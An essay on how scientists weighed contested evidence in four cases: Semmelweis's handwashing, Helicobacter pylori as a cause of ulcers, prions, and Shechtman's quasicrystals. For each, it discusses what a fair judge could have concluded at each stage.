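In March 1847 Semmelweis learned that Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died. A student had pricked Kolletschka's finger with a knife during an autopsy. The autopsy on Kolletschka himself found inflamed veins and lymph vessels, and inflammation around the lungs, heart, abdominal organs and brain. Semmelweis had seen the same damage in women who died of childbed fever and in their newborn babies.

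Semmelweis reasoned that Kolletschka had died of the same disease as the women. Matter from a corpse had caused Kolletschka's illness, so Semmelweis concluded that such matter must also have caused theirs. Medical students and their teachers went from the dissecting room to the maternity ward, while midwives did not dissect. Soap left a smell of corpses on the hands, which Semmelweis took as a sign that some of the matter remained, so he chose a chlorine solution to destroy it.

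The weak step in Semmelweis's argument is inferring the same cause from the same disease. Most physicians then defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage it left in the body, and believed that one disease could have many causes. On that view, Kolletschka's death showed that matter from corpses could produce this kind of illness, but only the handwashing could test whether it had done so in the maternity ward.

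### How strong the figures were

In April 1847, the last full month before the washing began, 18.3 percent of the first clinic's patients died. From June to December, 3.0 percent died. Semmelweis wrote that this was lower than in the second clinic, but by his own count only 1.0 percent of the second clinic's patients died in 1847. April was also an unusually bad month. From January to March, before anybody washed in chlorine, 2.9 percent of the first clinic's patients (27 of 928) had died. Semmelweis attributed the low winter figure to his predecessor, who had seldom visited the morgue, and the April deaths to the dissections he himself did after he returned. He may well have been right, but at the end of 1847 a sceptic could reasonably have said that a bad outbreak had ended.

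The figures for 1848 are much harder to dismiss. The first clinic's death rate stayed at or below 3.5 percent in all 12 months. Between 1841 and 1846 it had been that low in only 11 months, and never for more than three in a row. The hospital as a whole had not had such a good year since 1822.

Few doctors saw the numbers set out this way. The first printed notice, by the dermatologist Ferdinand von Hebra in December 1847, compared a death rate of 18 percent before washing with 2.45 percent after it. Kadar and Croft call these two averages unrepresentative, since the first came from April and May alone. Wieger published the yearly figures in 1849, and a Paris medical journal replied in 1850 that the fall might have another cause, given "the capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic, had the same objection, and Kadar and Croft think it was the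 main reason doctors rejected the theory. The objection is logically sound, but nobody who made it seems to have checked whether past fluctuations had ever kept deaths so low for a whole year, and none had in the previous quarter of a century.

Even a perfect record would not have fully settled whether the theory was right. Scholl imagines a case in which traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands cured the disease. Deaths would have fallen just the same, even though corpses had nothing to do with it. Semmelweis and a colleague, Georg Maria Lautner, therefore tried to produce the disease directly in rabbits. Scholl thinks they wanted to show how the disease developed, while Kadar and Croft think they wanted to answer the objection about coincidence. Wieger, who was convinced that Semmelweis was right, had tried to infect rabbits himself and failed.

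### "Only one cause"

Semmelweis claimed that washing saved lives, and also that decaying animal matter caused every case of the disease. His translator, K. Codell Carter, quotes him in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*: "in every case, without a single exception, I assume only one cause".

He soon had to widen his theory to explain new cases in his own clinic. At first he thought that one chlorine wash on entering the ward was enough, since nobody handled corpses there. In October 1847 the doctors began their rounds by examining a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, then washed with soap only, and 11 of the next 12 patients died. He concluded that matter from living bodies could also cause the disease. In November a woman with an infected knee lay in a ward where nearly everybody else died. Her infection was nowhere near the birth canal, so he decided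 that the air had carried the matter. He later added that some women became infected from their own tissue decaying inside them after the birth.

Each of these changes was reasonable, and the first led to better washing. Together they made the theory hard to refute, because almost any outbreak could be blamed on unnoticed decaying matter. In 1852 the death rate was higher in the midwives' clinic (5.7 percent) than in the medical students' clinic (4.0 percent), which would be surprising if corpses were the main source of the disease. Streptococcus bacteria probably caused many of these epidemics. They can live in the throats of healthy people, so washing only after contact with corpses or pus could not have stopped every outbreak.

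By 1861 Semmelweis had defined childbed fever as having a single cause, so a fever with any other cause did not count as childbed fever. One early critic complained that he had solved the problem with a verbal trick.

The dispute over the single cause also explains why Carl Braun, Semmelweis's best-known opponent, argued against him for years yet wrote that he enforced the washings strictly. Braun replaced Semmelweis as assistant in 1849. In a textbook, he listed infection from corpses as number 28 of 30 possible causes of childbed fever, but gave it nearly a third of his discussion. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, checked the deaths. Under Semmelweis's washing rule, 142 of 6,495 patients died, or 2.2 percent. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, there were only 66 more deaths than a 2.2 percent rate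 would have produced. A return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 more deaths.

Jadraque and Carter infer that the washing probably continued and that the dispute was mostly about the theory. They could not separate the effect of washing from that of Braun's other measures, such as better ventilation and a ban on examining patients on the same day as touching a corpse. In 1854, just after the period they studied, the death rate rose to 9.1 percent in the first clinic and 6.2 percent in the second, so whatever protection the clinics had did not last. Still, the popular story that Vienna rejected both Semmelweis and handwashing looks wrong, since Braun apparently adopted the practice while rejecting the theory behind it.

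### Hero, poor reasoner or victim of his time

Hempel used Semmelweis as a model of good method, in which a scientist proposes an explanation, works out what it implies and tests it. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers take him for, and that the long rejection of his views is therefore not puzzling. According to Kadar and Croft, one of her reasons is that he had twice claimed, unsuccessfully, to have found the only cause of childbed fever before he reached the final version of his theory.

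Kadar and Croft reply that Semmelweis never published the earlier versions. Hebra's first notice already mentioned sources other than corpses, and Wieger described a midwife who had infected many women with one dirty sponge. Kadar and Croft are right that doctors could not have lost patience with a series of announcements he never made. But this does not justify the claim of a single cause, because Semmelweis had good evidence for several sources of infection but none that ruled out others.

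Gillies (2005), in *Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine*, uses Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the set of shared assumptions within which a field works. He argues that in medicine these assumptions include how doctors classify diseases. Semmelweis classified childbed fever by its cause, but his colleagues did not classify diseases that way. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from a study by Niklas Juth and a colleague, who argue that doctors rejected Semmelweis's findings because the findings did not fit accepted thinking, not because the evidence was weak.

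This explains Braun's resistance well but the Paris editorial less well. The editors objected that one event following another does not prove a cause, and a doctor could raise that objection under any paradigm. Politics also contributed. The younger professors who backed Semmelweis were in a power struggle with Klein, and the authorities stopped a commission that would have compared the monthly deaths with each assistant's and student's work in the dissecting room. That comparison was probably the most informative test anyone proposed, and it required only records the hospital already had.

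Some writers blame Semmelweis's manner. He gave no public lecture on his work until May 1850, left Vienna that October and published his book more than ten years later. He followed it with open letters to his critics, one of whom he called a murderer. In a passage translated in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909), he wrote that the groans of dying women drowned out the voice of his heart. His delay in publishing certainly hurt him, since other people had to present his evidence and some did it badly. But the letters came more than a decade after Klein and the Paris editors had rejected the theory, so they cannot explain that rejection. Jadraque and Carter quote a fellow student from the Vienna years who remembered him as "a jolly companion". By 1864 Joseph Späth, whom Semmelweis had counted among his main opponents, had accepted his view and thought that nearly all obstetricians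 had too, although few admitted it.

### The bacteria Palmer did not find

Stomach ulcers also had an accepted explanation, stomach acid, and it had better evidence behind it than bad air did. By the early 1980s doctors could heal more than 90 percent of ulcers by neutralising or suppressing acid, compared with about 30 percent on placebo. Kimball Atwood, a physician, gives these figures in a 2010 post on the blog Science-Based Medicine. When patients stopped taking the drugs, their ulcers usually came back, and another course healed them again. This suggested that acid was necessary for an ulcer, but it did not show why some people got ulcers.

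Researchers had reported spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from 1,180 people. He found no such bacteria and concluded that earlier reports were due to contamination. Palmer had not used a silver stain, which later made the bacteria easy to see. More than half of the patients in Marshall's first series carried them, so hundreds of Palmer's subjects probably did as well. His large sample made the result look solid, but it could not make up for a method that missed the bacteria.

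The study had a lasting effect. Philosophers who model scientific communities now use it as a standard example of a misleading result. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and André Lefèvre found that antibiotics stopped the human stomach from turning urea into ammonia, which suggested that bacteria were producing the ammonia. Their audience at a congress in Washington was unreceptive because most specialists believed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. In the 1970s researchers using flexible endoscopes saw bacteria in 80 percent of patients with gastric ulcers. According to a teaching case from NSTA, the American science teachers' association, the researchers took the bacteria for *Pseudomonas*, a common contaminant of the instruments.

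### A hundred patients and one volunteer

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in inflamed stomach tissue in 1979, and Marshall joined him two years later. The laboratory's first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed because the staff threw out each culture after two days without growth. They left the thirty-fifth culture undisturbed over the Easter holiday of 1982, and after five days they found small colonies.

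In June 1984 *The Lancet* published their study of 100 consecutive patients who had come for an endoscopy. They found the bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 with a duodenal ulcer (just below the stomach) and 27 of the 31 with an ulcer of any kind. They managed to grow the bacteria from only 11 patients.

These counts show a strong association, but they don't establish that the bacteria caused the disease. The bacteria might instead settle in a stomach that is already inflamed. Half of the 16 patients whose stomachs looked normal through the endoscope also carried them, so infection alone was not enough to produce an ulcer. Marshall and Warren wrote only that the bacteria might be an important factor in these diseases, which was about as much as the data supported.

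Marshall then tried to infect pigs and failed. In mid-1984, after a colleague confirmed that his stomach was healthy, he drank a culture of the bacteria. He fell ill within about a week, and a biopsy on the tenth day showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, with the bacteria present. By the fourteenth day the inflammation had mostly cleared up.

The experiment showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, which answered part of the objection about the direction of causation. Marshall did not develop an ulcer, though popular accounts often say he did, including the headline of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"* credits him with proving that antibiotics cure ulcers, which his experiment could not have shown because he had no ulcer. The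 experiment also did not show that the infection lasted. Arthur Morris in New Zealand repeated it in 1987 and remained infected for three years.

Brendan Drumm and colleagues tested the other possibility in a study of children published the same year. Children with Crohn's disease or a critical illness can have an inflamed stomach for reasons unrelated to bacteria. If the bacteria settled wherever there was inflammation, these children should have had them too. The researchers found the bacteria only in children whose gastritis had no other known cause.

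### The relapse trials

Acid-reducing drugs already healed ulcers, so researchers needed to test whether killing the bacteria would stop ulcers from coming back. In 1988, Marshall's group published a double-blind trial of 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned patients to eight weeks of cimetidine, which reduces acid, or bismuth, which kills some bacteria, and added an antibiotic or a placebo for the first ten days. Bismuth with the antibiotic eliminated the infection in 70 percent of patients, bismuth alone in 27 percent and cimetidine alone in none. Within a year, 84 percent of healed ulcers returned in patients who still had the bacteria, compared with 21 percent in patients who no longer had them.

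Those last two figures compare patients whose infection cleared with patients whose infection persisted, rather than the groups that the researchers had assigned at random, so the patients might have differed in other ways. Most of those who lost the infection had also taken bismuth, which might protect the stomach in some other way. A careful sceptic in 1988 could have been impressed and still have asked for a trial that ruled out these explanations.

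Later trials answered most of this objection. David Graham of Houston, initially a sceptic, gave all his patients the acid-reducing drug ranitidine and some of them bismuth and two antibiotics as well. In 1992 he reported that duodenal ulcers returned within a year in 95 percent of patients on ranitidine alone and 12 percent of those who also took the other drugs. In 1993 an Austrian group went further by leaving out bismuth. All 104 of its patients took ranitidine, with either two antibiotics or placebos. Ulcers returned in 42 of 49 patients on placebo (86 percent) and 4 of 50 on antibiotics (8 percent).

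In February 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried Helicobacter pylori, whether it was their first ulcer or a recurrence. The panel did not recommend treating infected people who had no ulcer.

### Was the ulcer theory delayed?

The usual story of ten years of ridicule is partly true. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's conference abstract and ranked it in the bottom tenth of those it received. Several reviewers disliked the *Lancet* paper. When Lawrence Altman covered the theory for *The New York Times* in 1984, doctors reacted more defensively than he had ever seen in his years at the paper. Walter Peterson, a sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia".

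But specialists started work on the idea almost at once. A workshop in Brussels accepted the abstract that the Australians had turned down. *The Lancet* printed letters from Warren and Marshall in June 1983, and laboratories in several countries soon isolated the bacterium. British researchers reproduced the main findings in 1984, and Australia's medical research council fully funded Marshall's work the same year. In the terms used for continental drift, specialists took about a year to pursue the idea and about ten to accept it.

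Atwood argued in a 2004 essay for *Skeptical Inquirer* that ten years was a normal time for the trials that the claim required. The timeline mostly supports him. A relapse trial has to recruit patients, treat them for weeks and follow them for a year, and it can test the claim only if the treatment reliably kills the bacteria. Marshall's first attempt at a trial, in 1983, failed. Four years from the *Lancet* paper to the 1988 trial was fast. The period from 1988 to 1994 is harder to judge, but researchers ran the cleaner trials during those years.

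His argument works less well for ordinary practice. American health officials estimated in 1995 that only about 5 percent of ulcer patients were getting antibiotics, even though evidence was no longer lacking. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, says that decades passed before most doctors prescribed them, but that is an exaggeration, since the article was written only 22 years after the first letters.

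The charge of delay is also stronger for the years before 1979 than for the years after. Atwood answers that nobody could have done much earlier, because doctors could not easily take samples from living stomachs until the late 1970s and nobody had grown any species of *Helicobacter* before 1968. That explains why nobody proved the theory, but not why so few people followed up Lieber and Lefèvre's result or repeated Palmer's study with a different stain, since Palmer's biopsies show that doctors could take samples in 1954.

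### John Lykoudis

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, did act on the idea. He decided in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers and put together a pill containing several antibacterial drugs. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost no failures. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, and the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas two years later for distributing an unapproved medicine. He died in 1980.

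Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but admits that he looked just like a quack. Lykoudis relied on testimonials, kept no usable record of outcomes, sold the pill for colitis as well, and sought help from politicians. Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who promoted an unorthodox cancer treatment and also said that all he wanted was a fair trial. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria he blamed, and when regulators asked which bacteria he meant, he suggested various known species without making a strong case for any.

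Even now the evidence that his pill worked is thin. The first reason his biographers give for believing it did is that what we now know about ulcers makes it plausible, which is hindsight. Without that knowledge, a judge in 1967 would have had to weigh his testimonials against the poor record of similar claims. Early in the century some psychiatrists had blamed insanity on bacteria in the mouth and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons. Atwood, as a medical student in the 1970s, would have bet that sarcoidosis and Crohn's disease were infections, but three decades of searching had not found the microbes responsible.

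But in 1967 Lykoudis also asked the Greek health minister for a trial with 100 patients, 50 on his pill and 50 on the standard treatment. He said the experts' refusal to approve the pill was understandable, "but their refusal to test it is not!" The regulators had no good reason to accept his claim, but they should have tested it, because the trial was small, ulcers were common, and a clear result either way would have been useful.

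### What a culture added

The drop in Vienna from 11.4 percent to 1.3 percent between 1846 and 1848 is proportionally about as large as the drop from 86 to 8 percent in the Austrian ulcer trial. The size of the effect therefore doesn't explain why specialists accepted the bacterial cause of ulcers in ten years, while Semmelweis's claim met much more resistance. The studies also differed in design. The Austrian researchers compared randomly assigned patients treated over the same period, while Semmelweis compared the women of 1848 with those of earlier years, so his result was open to the objection about epidemics.

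He might have met that objection if other hospitals had repeated his success with the same method. Some doctors did try it, and Braun, an opponent in Vienna, kept deaths low. But when deaths rose again, nobody could tell whether the theory had failed or the staff had washed badly, because the only test for the harmful matter was whether a doctor's hands smelled. Both sides could therefore explain away contrary results, Semmelweis by blaming careless washing and his critics by crediting luck.

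Marshall's opponents could grow the bacterium themselves, look for it in their own patients and check whether treatment had cleared it. When ulcers returned in the 1988 trial, the researchers could see whether the patient was still infected. A sceptic such as Graham could therefore tell a failure of the drugs from a failure of the theory without relying on Marshall's word.

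## Prions and quasicrystals: two results that contradicted textbook rules

Two claims that surfaced a day apart in April 1982 seemed to break general scientific laws, whereas bacteria in the stomach had only surprised specialists. On 8 April Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, photographed a metal alloy's diffraction pattern, which had a symmetry that textbook rules did not allow in crystals. On 9 April *Science* published a paper by Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, who proposed that an infectious brain disease comes from a particle made largely, and perhaps wholly, of protein. Both men had the usual training and laboratories, so a judge could not have dismissed either for lack of credentials.

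### Why infection seemed to need genes

Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. Two human diseases, kuru and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, cause similar brain damage. Injecting brain tissue from an animal with scrapie into a healthy one transmits the disease. The recipient ends up with far more infectious material than it received, so something must be making copies. Every pathogen then understood copied itself through nucleic acid (DNA or RNA), whose strands can serve as templates for new ones. Proteins have no such way to copy their amino acid sequence. Francis Crick's "central dogma" of molecular biology held that sequence information does not pass from one protein to another.

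The obvious guess was therefore a slow-acting virus. *Human prion diseases and the prion protein* quotes a 1973 description in which the cause was still "filterable viruses with strange physical and biological properties".

### Alper's radiation and Griffith's seeds

The strangeness showed up most clearly under radiation. A large target takes a hit sooner than a small one. If a single hit disables an agent, the share that survives a dose *D* is

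e^(−*D*/*D*₀)

where *D*₀ is larger for smaller agents. Tikvah Alper, a radiobiologist in London, measured how much radiation scrapie could withstand. *How an Infection of Sheep Revealed Prion Mechanisms in Alzheimer's Disease* reports her estimate that the agent was about 90 percent smaller than the smallest known virus.

Alper, Cramp and Haig (1967), in *Does the Agent of Scrapie Replicate without Nucleic Acid?*, then exposed the scrapie agent to ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 254–265 and 280–285 nanometres. Nucleic acid absorbs ultraviolet most strongly near 260 nanometres, yet the agent stayed infectious after doses that would have killed any known virus. Raymond Latarjet's group in France later found that the wavelengths that did harm the agent were roughly those that harm proteins, according to *Viroids, Satellite RNAs and Prions*.

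These results were better evidence for a small agent than for a protein one. The plant pathologist Theodor Diener, who had discovered that a bare loop of RNA (a viroid) causes a potato disease, suggested that scrapie might have a similar cause. He recalls in *Of Viroids and Prions* that scrapie researchers had apparently not considered this. According to *Kuru*, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health also warned that size estimates from radiation were probably too low. One reason is that a clump of particles stays infectious until radiation has hit every particle in it, which can make each one seem more resistant, and therefore smaller, than it is.

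In *Self replication and scrapie* (1967), the mathematician John Griffith worked out how a protein could multiply. He pointed out that one chain of amino acids might fold into more than one shape. In the version closest to today's theory, the animal already makes the protein in a harmless shape. A few misfolded molecules arrive from outside and act as seeds, as a crystal does in a saturated solution. Normal molecules that join the seed take on its shape. *Types and Strains* quotes his assurance that a protein agent need not cause "the whole theoretical structure of molecular biology to come tumbling down".

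An infectious protein could exist without violating Crick's central dogma, because the animal's own gene would still supply the sequence and only the fold would pass from protein to protein. Crick mentioned scrapie in 1970 as an unsolved problem for molecular biology. A judge who rejected an infectious protein in 1967 because it violated the central dogma would have misread the dogma. A better reason for doubt would have been that nobody had yet identified such a protein.

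### What Prusiner claimed in 1982

Prusiner spent the next decade testing what destroyed partly purified scrapie material. His paper, *Novel proteinaceous infectious particles cause scrapie* (1982), gave six lines of evidence that the agent contains a protein it needs to infect, including that protein-cutting enzymes reduce infectivity. Five procedures that specifically attack nucleic acid had no effect. RNA-cutting enzymes destroy viroids but protein-cutting enzymes do not, so these results counted heavily against Diener's proposal. The paper also reported that the smallest form of the agent may have a molecular weight of 50,000 or less, which would leave little room for a viral genome and its coat.

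Prusiner named the agent a "prion", for proteinaceous infectious particle. The name committed him to less than his critics thought. *Molecular biology of prion diseases* (Prusiner, 2016), a reposted review from 1991, lists three structures that were still possible: an ordinary virus whose nucleic acid encodes its proteins, a protein with a small piece of nucleic acid, and a protein alone. Many scientists nonetheless called the third idea heretical. The historical essay *The prion challenge to the 'central dogma' of molecular biology, 1965-1991* sets out to explain why.

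Sceptics fairly objected that five failed attempts to destroy a nucleic acid did not show that none was there, because a tight protein coat might protect it. Robert Rohwer at the National Institutes of Health found that boiling destroyed all but a very small fraction of scrapie infectivity. If he was right, the agent's famous toughness was a property of only a few unusual particles, and the rest behaved much more like a virus.

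### A gene in healthy animals

Prusiner's group isolated a protein, PrP, from infected hamster brains. In 1985 he and Charles Weissmann of Zurich found the gene for it in the hamster's own DNA but not in the infectious material (*RNA as the stone guest of protein aggregation* gives a short account). Bruce Chesebro and Richard Race in Montana found that healthy brains also make the messenger RNA for PrP.

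Because every healthy hamster makes PrP, the protein seemed more likely to be debris from the disease than the infection itself. However, protein-cutting enzymes digest normal PrP completely but leave a tough core of the diseased form. Finding PrP in healthy animals ruled out an agent that brings its own PrP gene, but it was consistent with the host protein with two shapes that Griffith had described 18 years earlier.

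Weissmann's group then tested the debris explanation by removing the gene for PrP. In 1993 Hansruedi Büeler and colleagues reported injecting scrapie into normal mice and mice that could not make PrP. All the normal mice died within six months. The mice without PrP had no symptoms for at least 13 months, and the agent did not multiply in them.

The finding that mice without PrP did not develop scrapie should have moved a fair judge more than any other evidence on prions. If PrP was only debris, these mice should have sickened like the others. Griffith's theory required them to be immune because the seeds would have nothing to convert. A virus that used PrP to enter cells would also have spared them, so the experiment did not show that PrP was the entire agent. By 1993 a judge could reasonably have thought the protein-only theory more likely than not while still asking for proof that nothing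 else was present.

### Strains and the hunt for a virus

The sceptics' best argument was that scrapie has many strains, which kill after different lengths of time and damage different parts of the brain. The strains keep these traits when researchers pass them through animals with identical PrP genes. Virus strains differ because their genes differ, but it was unclear how one protein with a single sequence could produce different strains.

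Weissmann (1991), in *A 'unified theory' of prion propagation*, took the objection seriously even though he found the evidence for an infectious protein very persuasive. He suggested that the protein could infect by itself while a small accompanying nucleic acid determined the strain. This was a sensible compromise at the time, and it gave critics something specific to look for.

The first good answer came in June 1995, in *Non-genetic propagation of strain-specific properties of scrapie prion protein*. Richard Bessen and colleagues studied two strains, called hyper and drowsy, of a mink disease they had adapted to hamsters. An enzyme cuts the diseased PrP of the two strains at different places. When the researchers mixed each strain with normal PrP in a test tube, the normal protein took on that strain's cutting pattern. In 1996 Prusiner's group obtained a similar result in living mice,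 using material from two inherited human diseases. So a protein's shape could pass on at least one strain difference without new genes.

The seeds in these experiments came from diseased brains, though, and might have contained something else. Bessen told BioWorld that nobody had yet done the definitive experiment to exclude a nucleic acid. Prusiner received the Nobel Prize two years later. His published lecture, *Prions* (Prusiner, 1998), stated flatly that prions lack nucleic acid. It fitted the evidence better where it said only that they "seem to be composed exclusively of a modified protein".

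The search for a virus continued. In 2005 Jiri Safar and others in Prusiner's group reported that their purified material could not contain even one nucleic acid per infectious unit that was longer than about 25 nucleotides. The smallest viroids have about ten times as many nucleotides.

Laura Manuelidis of Yale has been the most persistent critic. In 2007 she and her colleagues reported virus-like particles 25 nanometres across in infected cells. In 2016 she and Sotirios Botsios reported that enzymes that cut nucleic acids lowered the infectivity of two agents by at least 99 percent without visibly changing PrP. That result contradicts the older enzyme tests. Taken alone, it would be a good reason to reopen the question, but by then other laboratories had made infectious material from ingredients that should have contained no virus.

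### Infectious protein made in the laboratory

The first attempt was only partly convincing. In 2004 Giuseppe Legname and colleagues in Prusiner's laboratory made part of the mouse protein in bacteria, let it clump into fibres and injected it into mice. The mice fell ill after 380 to 660 days. But they had been bred to produce large amounts of the same shortened protein, so critics could argue that the injection had only hastened a disease they would have developed anyway.

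Fei Wang, Jiyan Ma and colleagues removed this difficulty in 2010. They made mouse PrP in bacteria, converted it to the diseased form with a synthetic lipid and RNA from mouse liver, and injected it into ordinary mice. The mice showed symptoms after about 130 days, were terminally ill at about 150, and could pass the disease on. The RNA came from healthy mice and so was not a scrapie genome, but sceptics could still object to its presence. In 2012 a group at Dartmouth answered that objection by producing infectious PrP with a single lipid from cell membranes and no nucleic acid. Prions may therefore need a helper molecule to form, but not one that carries genes.

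Microscopy has since shown how a shape might copy itself. In 2021 Allison Kraus and colleagues published a structure of hamster prions at a resolution of 3.1 ångströms, fine enough to trace the protein chain. Each PrP molecule lies flat across the fibre like the rung of a ladder, so the exposed end of the fibre could serve as a template for the next molecule. In 2023 Szymon Manka and colleagues compared two mouse prion strains made from PrP with the same sequence and found two different folds. This is far more direct evidence against the strain objection than cutting patterns were, though an average image of many fibres could miss a rare companion particle. The infection experiments of 2010 and 2012 are better evidence on whether such a particle is involved.

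### Why a crystal cannot have fivefold symmetry

For quasicrystals, the rule in question was a theorem. In a periodic crystal, one arrangement of atoms repeats at regular intervals in every direction. Choose two matching points in such a crystal, a distance *a* apart, so that no two matching points are closer. If the crystal looks the same after a turn through an angle θ, then turning each point about the other, in opposite directions, produces two more matching points. The distance between the new points is the absolute value of

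*a*(1 − 2 cos θ)

For a quarter turn, the distance between the new points is *a*, which is allowed. For a sixth of a turn it is zero, so the new points coincide. For a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, it is 0.38*a*, which contradicts the choice of *a* as the shortest distance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) gives the same argument in pictures, showing that repeating the step would crowd fivefold axes together without limit.

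This theorem still stands, but crystallographers also held a second belief that was mistaken. When X-rays or electrons pass through a periodic crystal, the scattered waves reinforce each other only in certain directions and make a pattern of sharp spots. Crystallographers had come to assume the converse, that only a periodic structure can produce sharp spots. In *Discovery of quasicrystals*, Gratias and Quiquandon (2019) call this assumption a widely accepted fallacy.

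The function cos *x* + cos(√2 *x*) shows why. It contains just two frequencies, so its spectrum is two sharp lines, but it never repeats exactly because √2 is irrational. Mathematicians had studied such functions since the 1920s. Crystallographers already knew of crystals with a ripple whose wavelength did not fit the underlying lattice, and these also gave sharp diffraction spots. A judge in 1982 could have learned from the existing literature that the second rule was false, but only by looking outside the usual textbooks.

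### Ten spots, counted twice

Shechtman was studying aluminium–manganese alloys that colleagues had cooled very rapidly. One grain with six aluminium atoms for each manganese atom produced a ring of ten sharp spots, and he wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook. He counted the spots in both directions. He tilted the sample and found more symmetry axes, arranged like those of an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 triangular faces and six fivefold axes.

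The ordinary explanation was twinning, in which several crystals grow together at regular angles and their combined pattern appears to have a forbidden symmetry. *Quasicrystals* (Cahn, 2001) explains that this was plausible because certain planes in a cubic crystal meet at 70.5 degrees. Five wedges of ordinary crystal therefore almost complete a circle, leaving a gap of about 7 degrees that a little strain can close. John Cahn's first reaction was "Go away, Dany," even though he had invited Shechtman to the laboratory.

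Shechtman tested for twins on the same day. If five twinned crystals had produced the pattern together, different spots should have come from different parts of the grain, but he traced every spot to the whole grain. He also narrowed the electron beam until it was too small to cover several twins at once, and the full pattern remained. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) gives the beam's width as 20 nanometres, while Munro's short history, *Quasicrystals*, gives about 10. Each twin is an ordinary crystal and would have produced rows of evenly spaced spots, but the pattern had no such rows.

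Even so, more than two years passed before he published. Colleagues kept suggesting that he had seen twinned crystals, and he had no theory of what he had found. In 1984 the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a long paper he had written with Ilan Blech because it would not interest the journal's readers, a reason unrelated to whether the result was true. Cahn and the French crystallographer Denis Gratias helped write a shorter paper about only the forbidden symmetry, and *Physical Review Letters* published it on 12 November.

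A theoretical explanation followed within six weeks. Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt in Pennsylvania had been studying a three-dimensional version of Roger Penrose's tilings, which cover a plane with two shapes in an orderly pattern that never repeats. Without knowing of Shechtman's work, they had calculated that atoms arranged this way would give sharp spots with icosahedral symmetry. Their pattern matched his closely along the fivefold and threefold axes, but it had more spots along the twofold axes than he had observed. They called the structure a quasicrystal.

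Agreement between a measurement and an independent calculation is strong evidence, but here it did not settle everything. Blech had proposed a simpler structure, a kind of glass in which icosahedra join at random but all face the same way, and this could also give fairly sharp spots. Physics Today's *Forbidden fivefold symmetry may indicate quasicrystal phase* (1985) said that the true sharpness of the spots "remains an open experimental question". Shechtman's grains were too small for X-ray study of single crystals, and rapid cooling had left them full of defects.

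### Pauling's twins

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, became the best-known opponent of quasicrystals. In *Nature* in October 1985, he proposed that the material consisted of cubic crystals joined in groups of twenty around an icosahedral seed. Their repeating cell was unusually large, 2.67 nanometres wide and containing 1,168 atoms. Cahn's team had searched for ordinary cells only up to 2.5 nanometres. According to Cahn, Pauling put the chance that his cell was wrong at 1 in 10,000. Anyone who wanted a language model to judge the dispute on the evidence alone would have to remove Pauling's name, because his standing could sway the verdict.

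Pauling's proposal was hard to refute because it relied on large cells. The possible spots of a periodic crystal lie on a regular grid that becomes finer as the cell grows, so a cell with enough atoms will have a grid point close to any observed spot. Pauling had fitted powder data, which combine the spots from many grains into a single series of peaks and lose their directions. His cell did not fit the single-grain pattern that Shechtman's group had already published. A judge in October 1985 could therefore have rejected this particular structure without any new experiment.

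High-resolution images taken in France that January also counted against twins, and several groups replied to Pauling in *Nature* in January 1986. A year later he proposed a different cell in *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987). By 1991 his was the heterodox claim, and his *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (1991) needed a cell of about 12,100 atoms for an alloy of palladium, uranium and silicon. Changing a model to fit new data is normal, but *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* notes that nobody had found the boundaries between the twins. Cahn knew of nobody who had found either of Pauling's first two structures.

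It is less clear how widely other scientists shared his doubts. Gratias and Quiquandon say that quasicrystals won easy acceptance everywhere except among some American crystallographers, while Physics Today reports that most crystallographers were suspicious. Gratias was one of the discoverers and may remember the acceptance better than the suspicion. But scientists submitted about 300 papers on quasicrystals in 1985, so many were willing to study them, whether or not they accepted them.

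### Sharper spots

The complete diffraction pattern from a patch of a single grain should have changed a fair judge's opinion more than any other evidence. Shechtman obtained it in 1982, and other scientists could read about it from November 1984. Before then, a fivefold pattern almost certainly meant twinned crystals, but the single-grain pattern removed the main reason to assume twinning. It left two serious alternatives, Blech's glass and a single crystal with a very large unit cell.

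Better samples decided between the competing explanations of the diffraction spots. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan made an icosahedral alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that stayed stable without rapid cooling, so they could grow it slowly into large, nearly perfect grains. Its spots were extremely sharp, though random joins between icosahedra should have blurred them. Steinhardt and others calculated that a periodic crystal could match them only if each repeating cell held hundreds of thousands of atoms.

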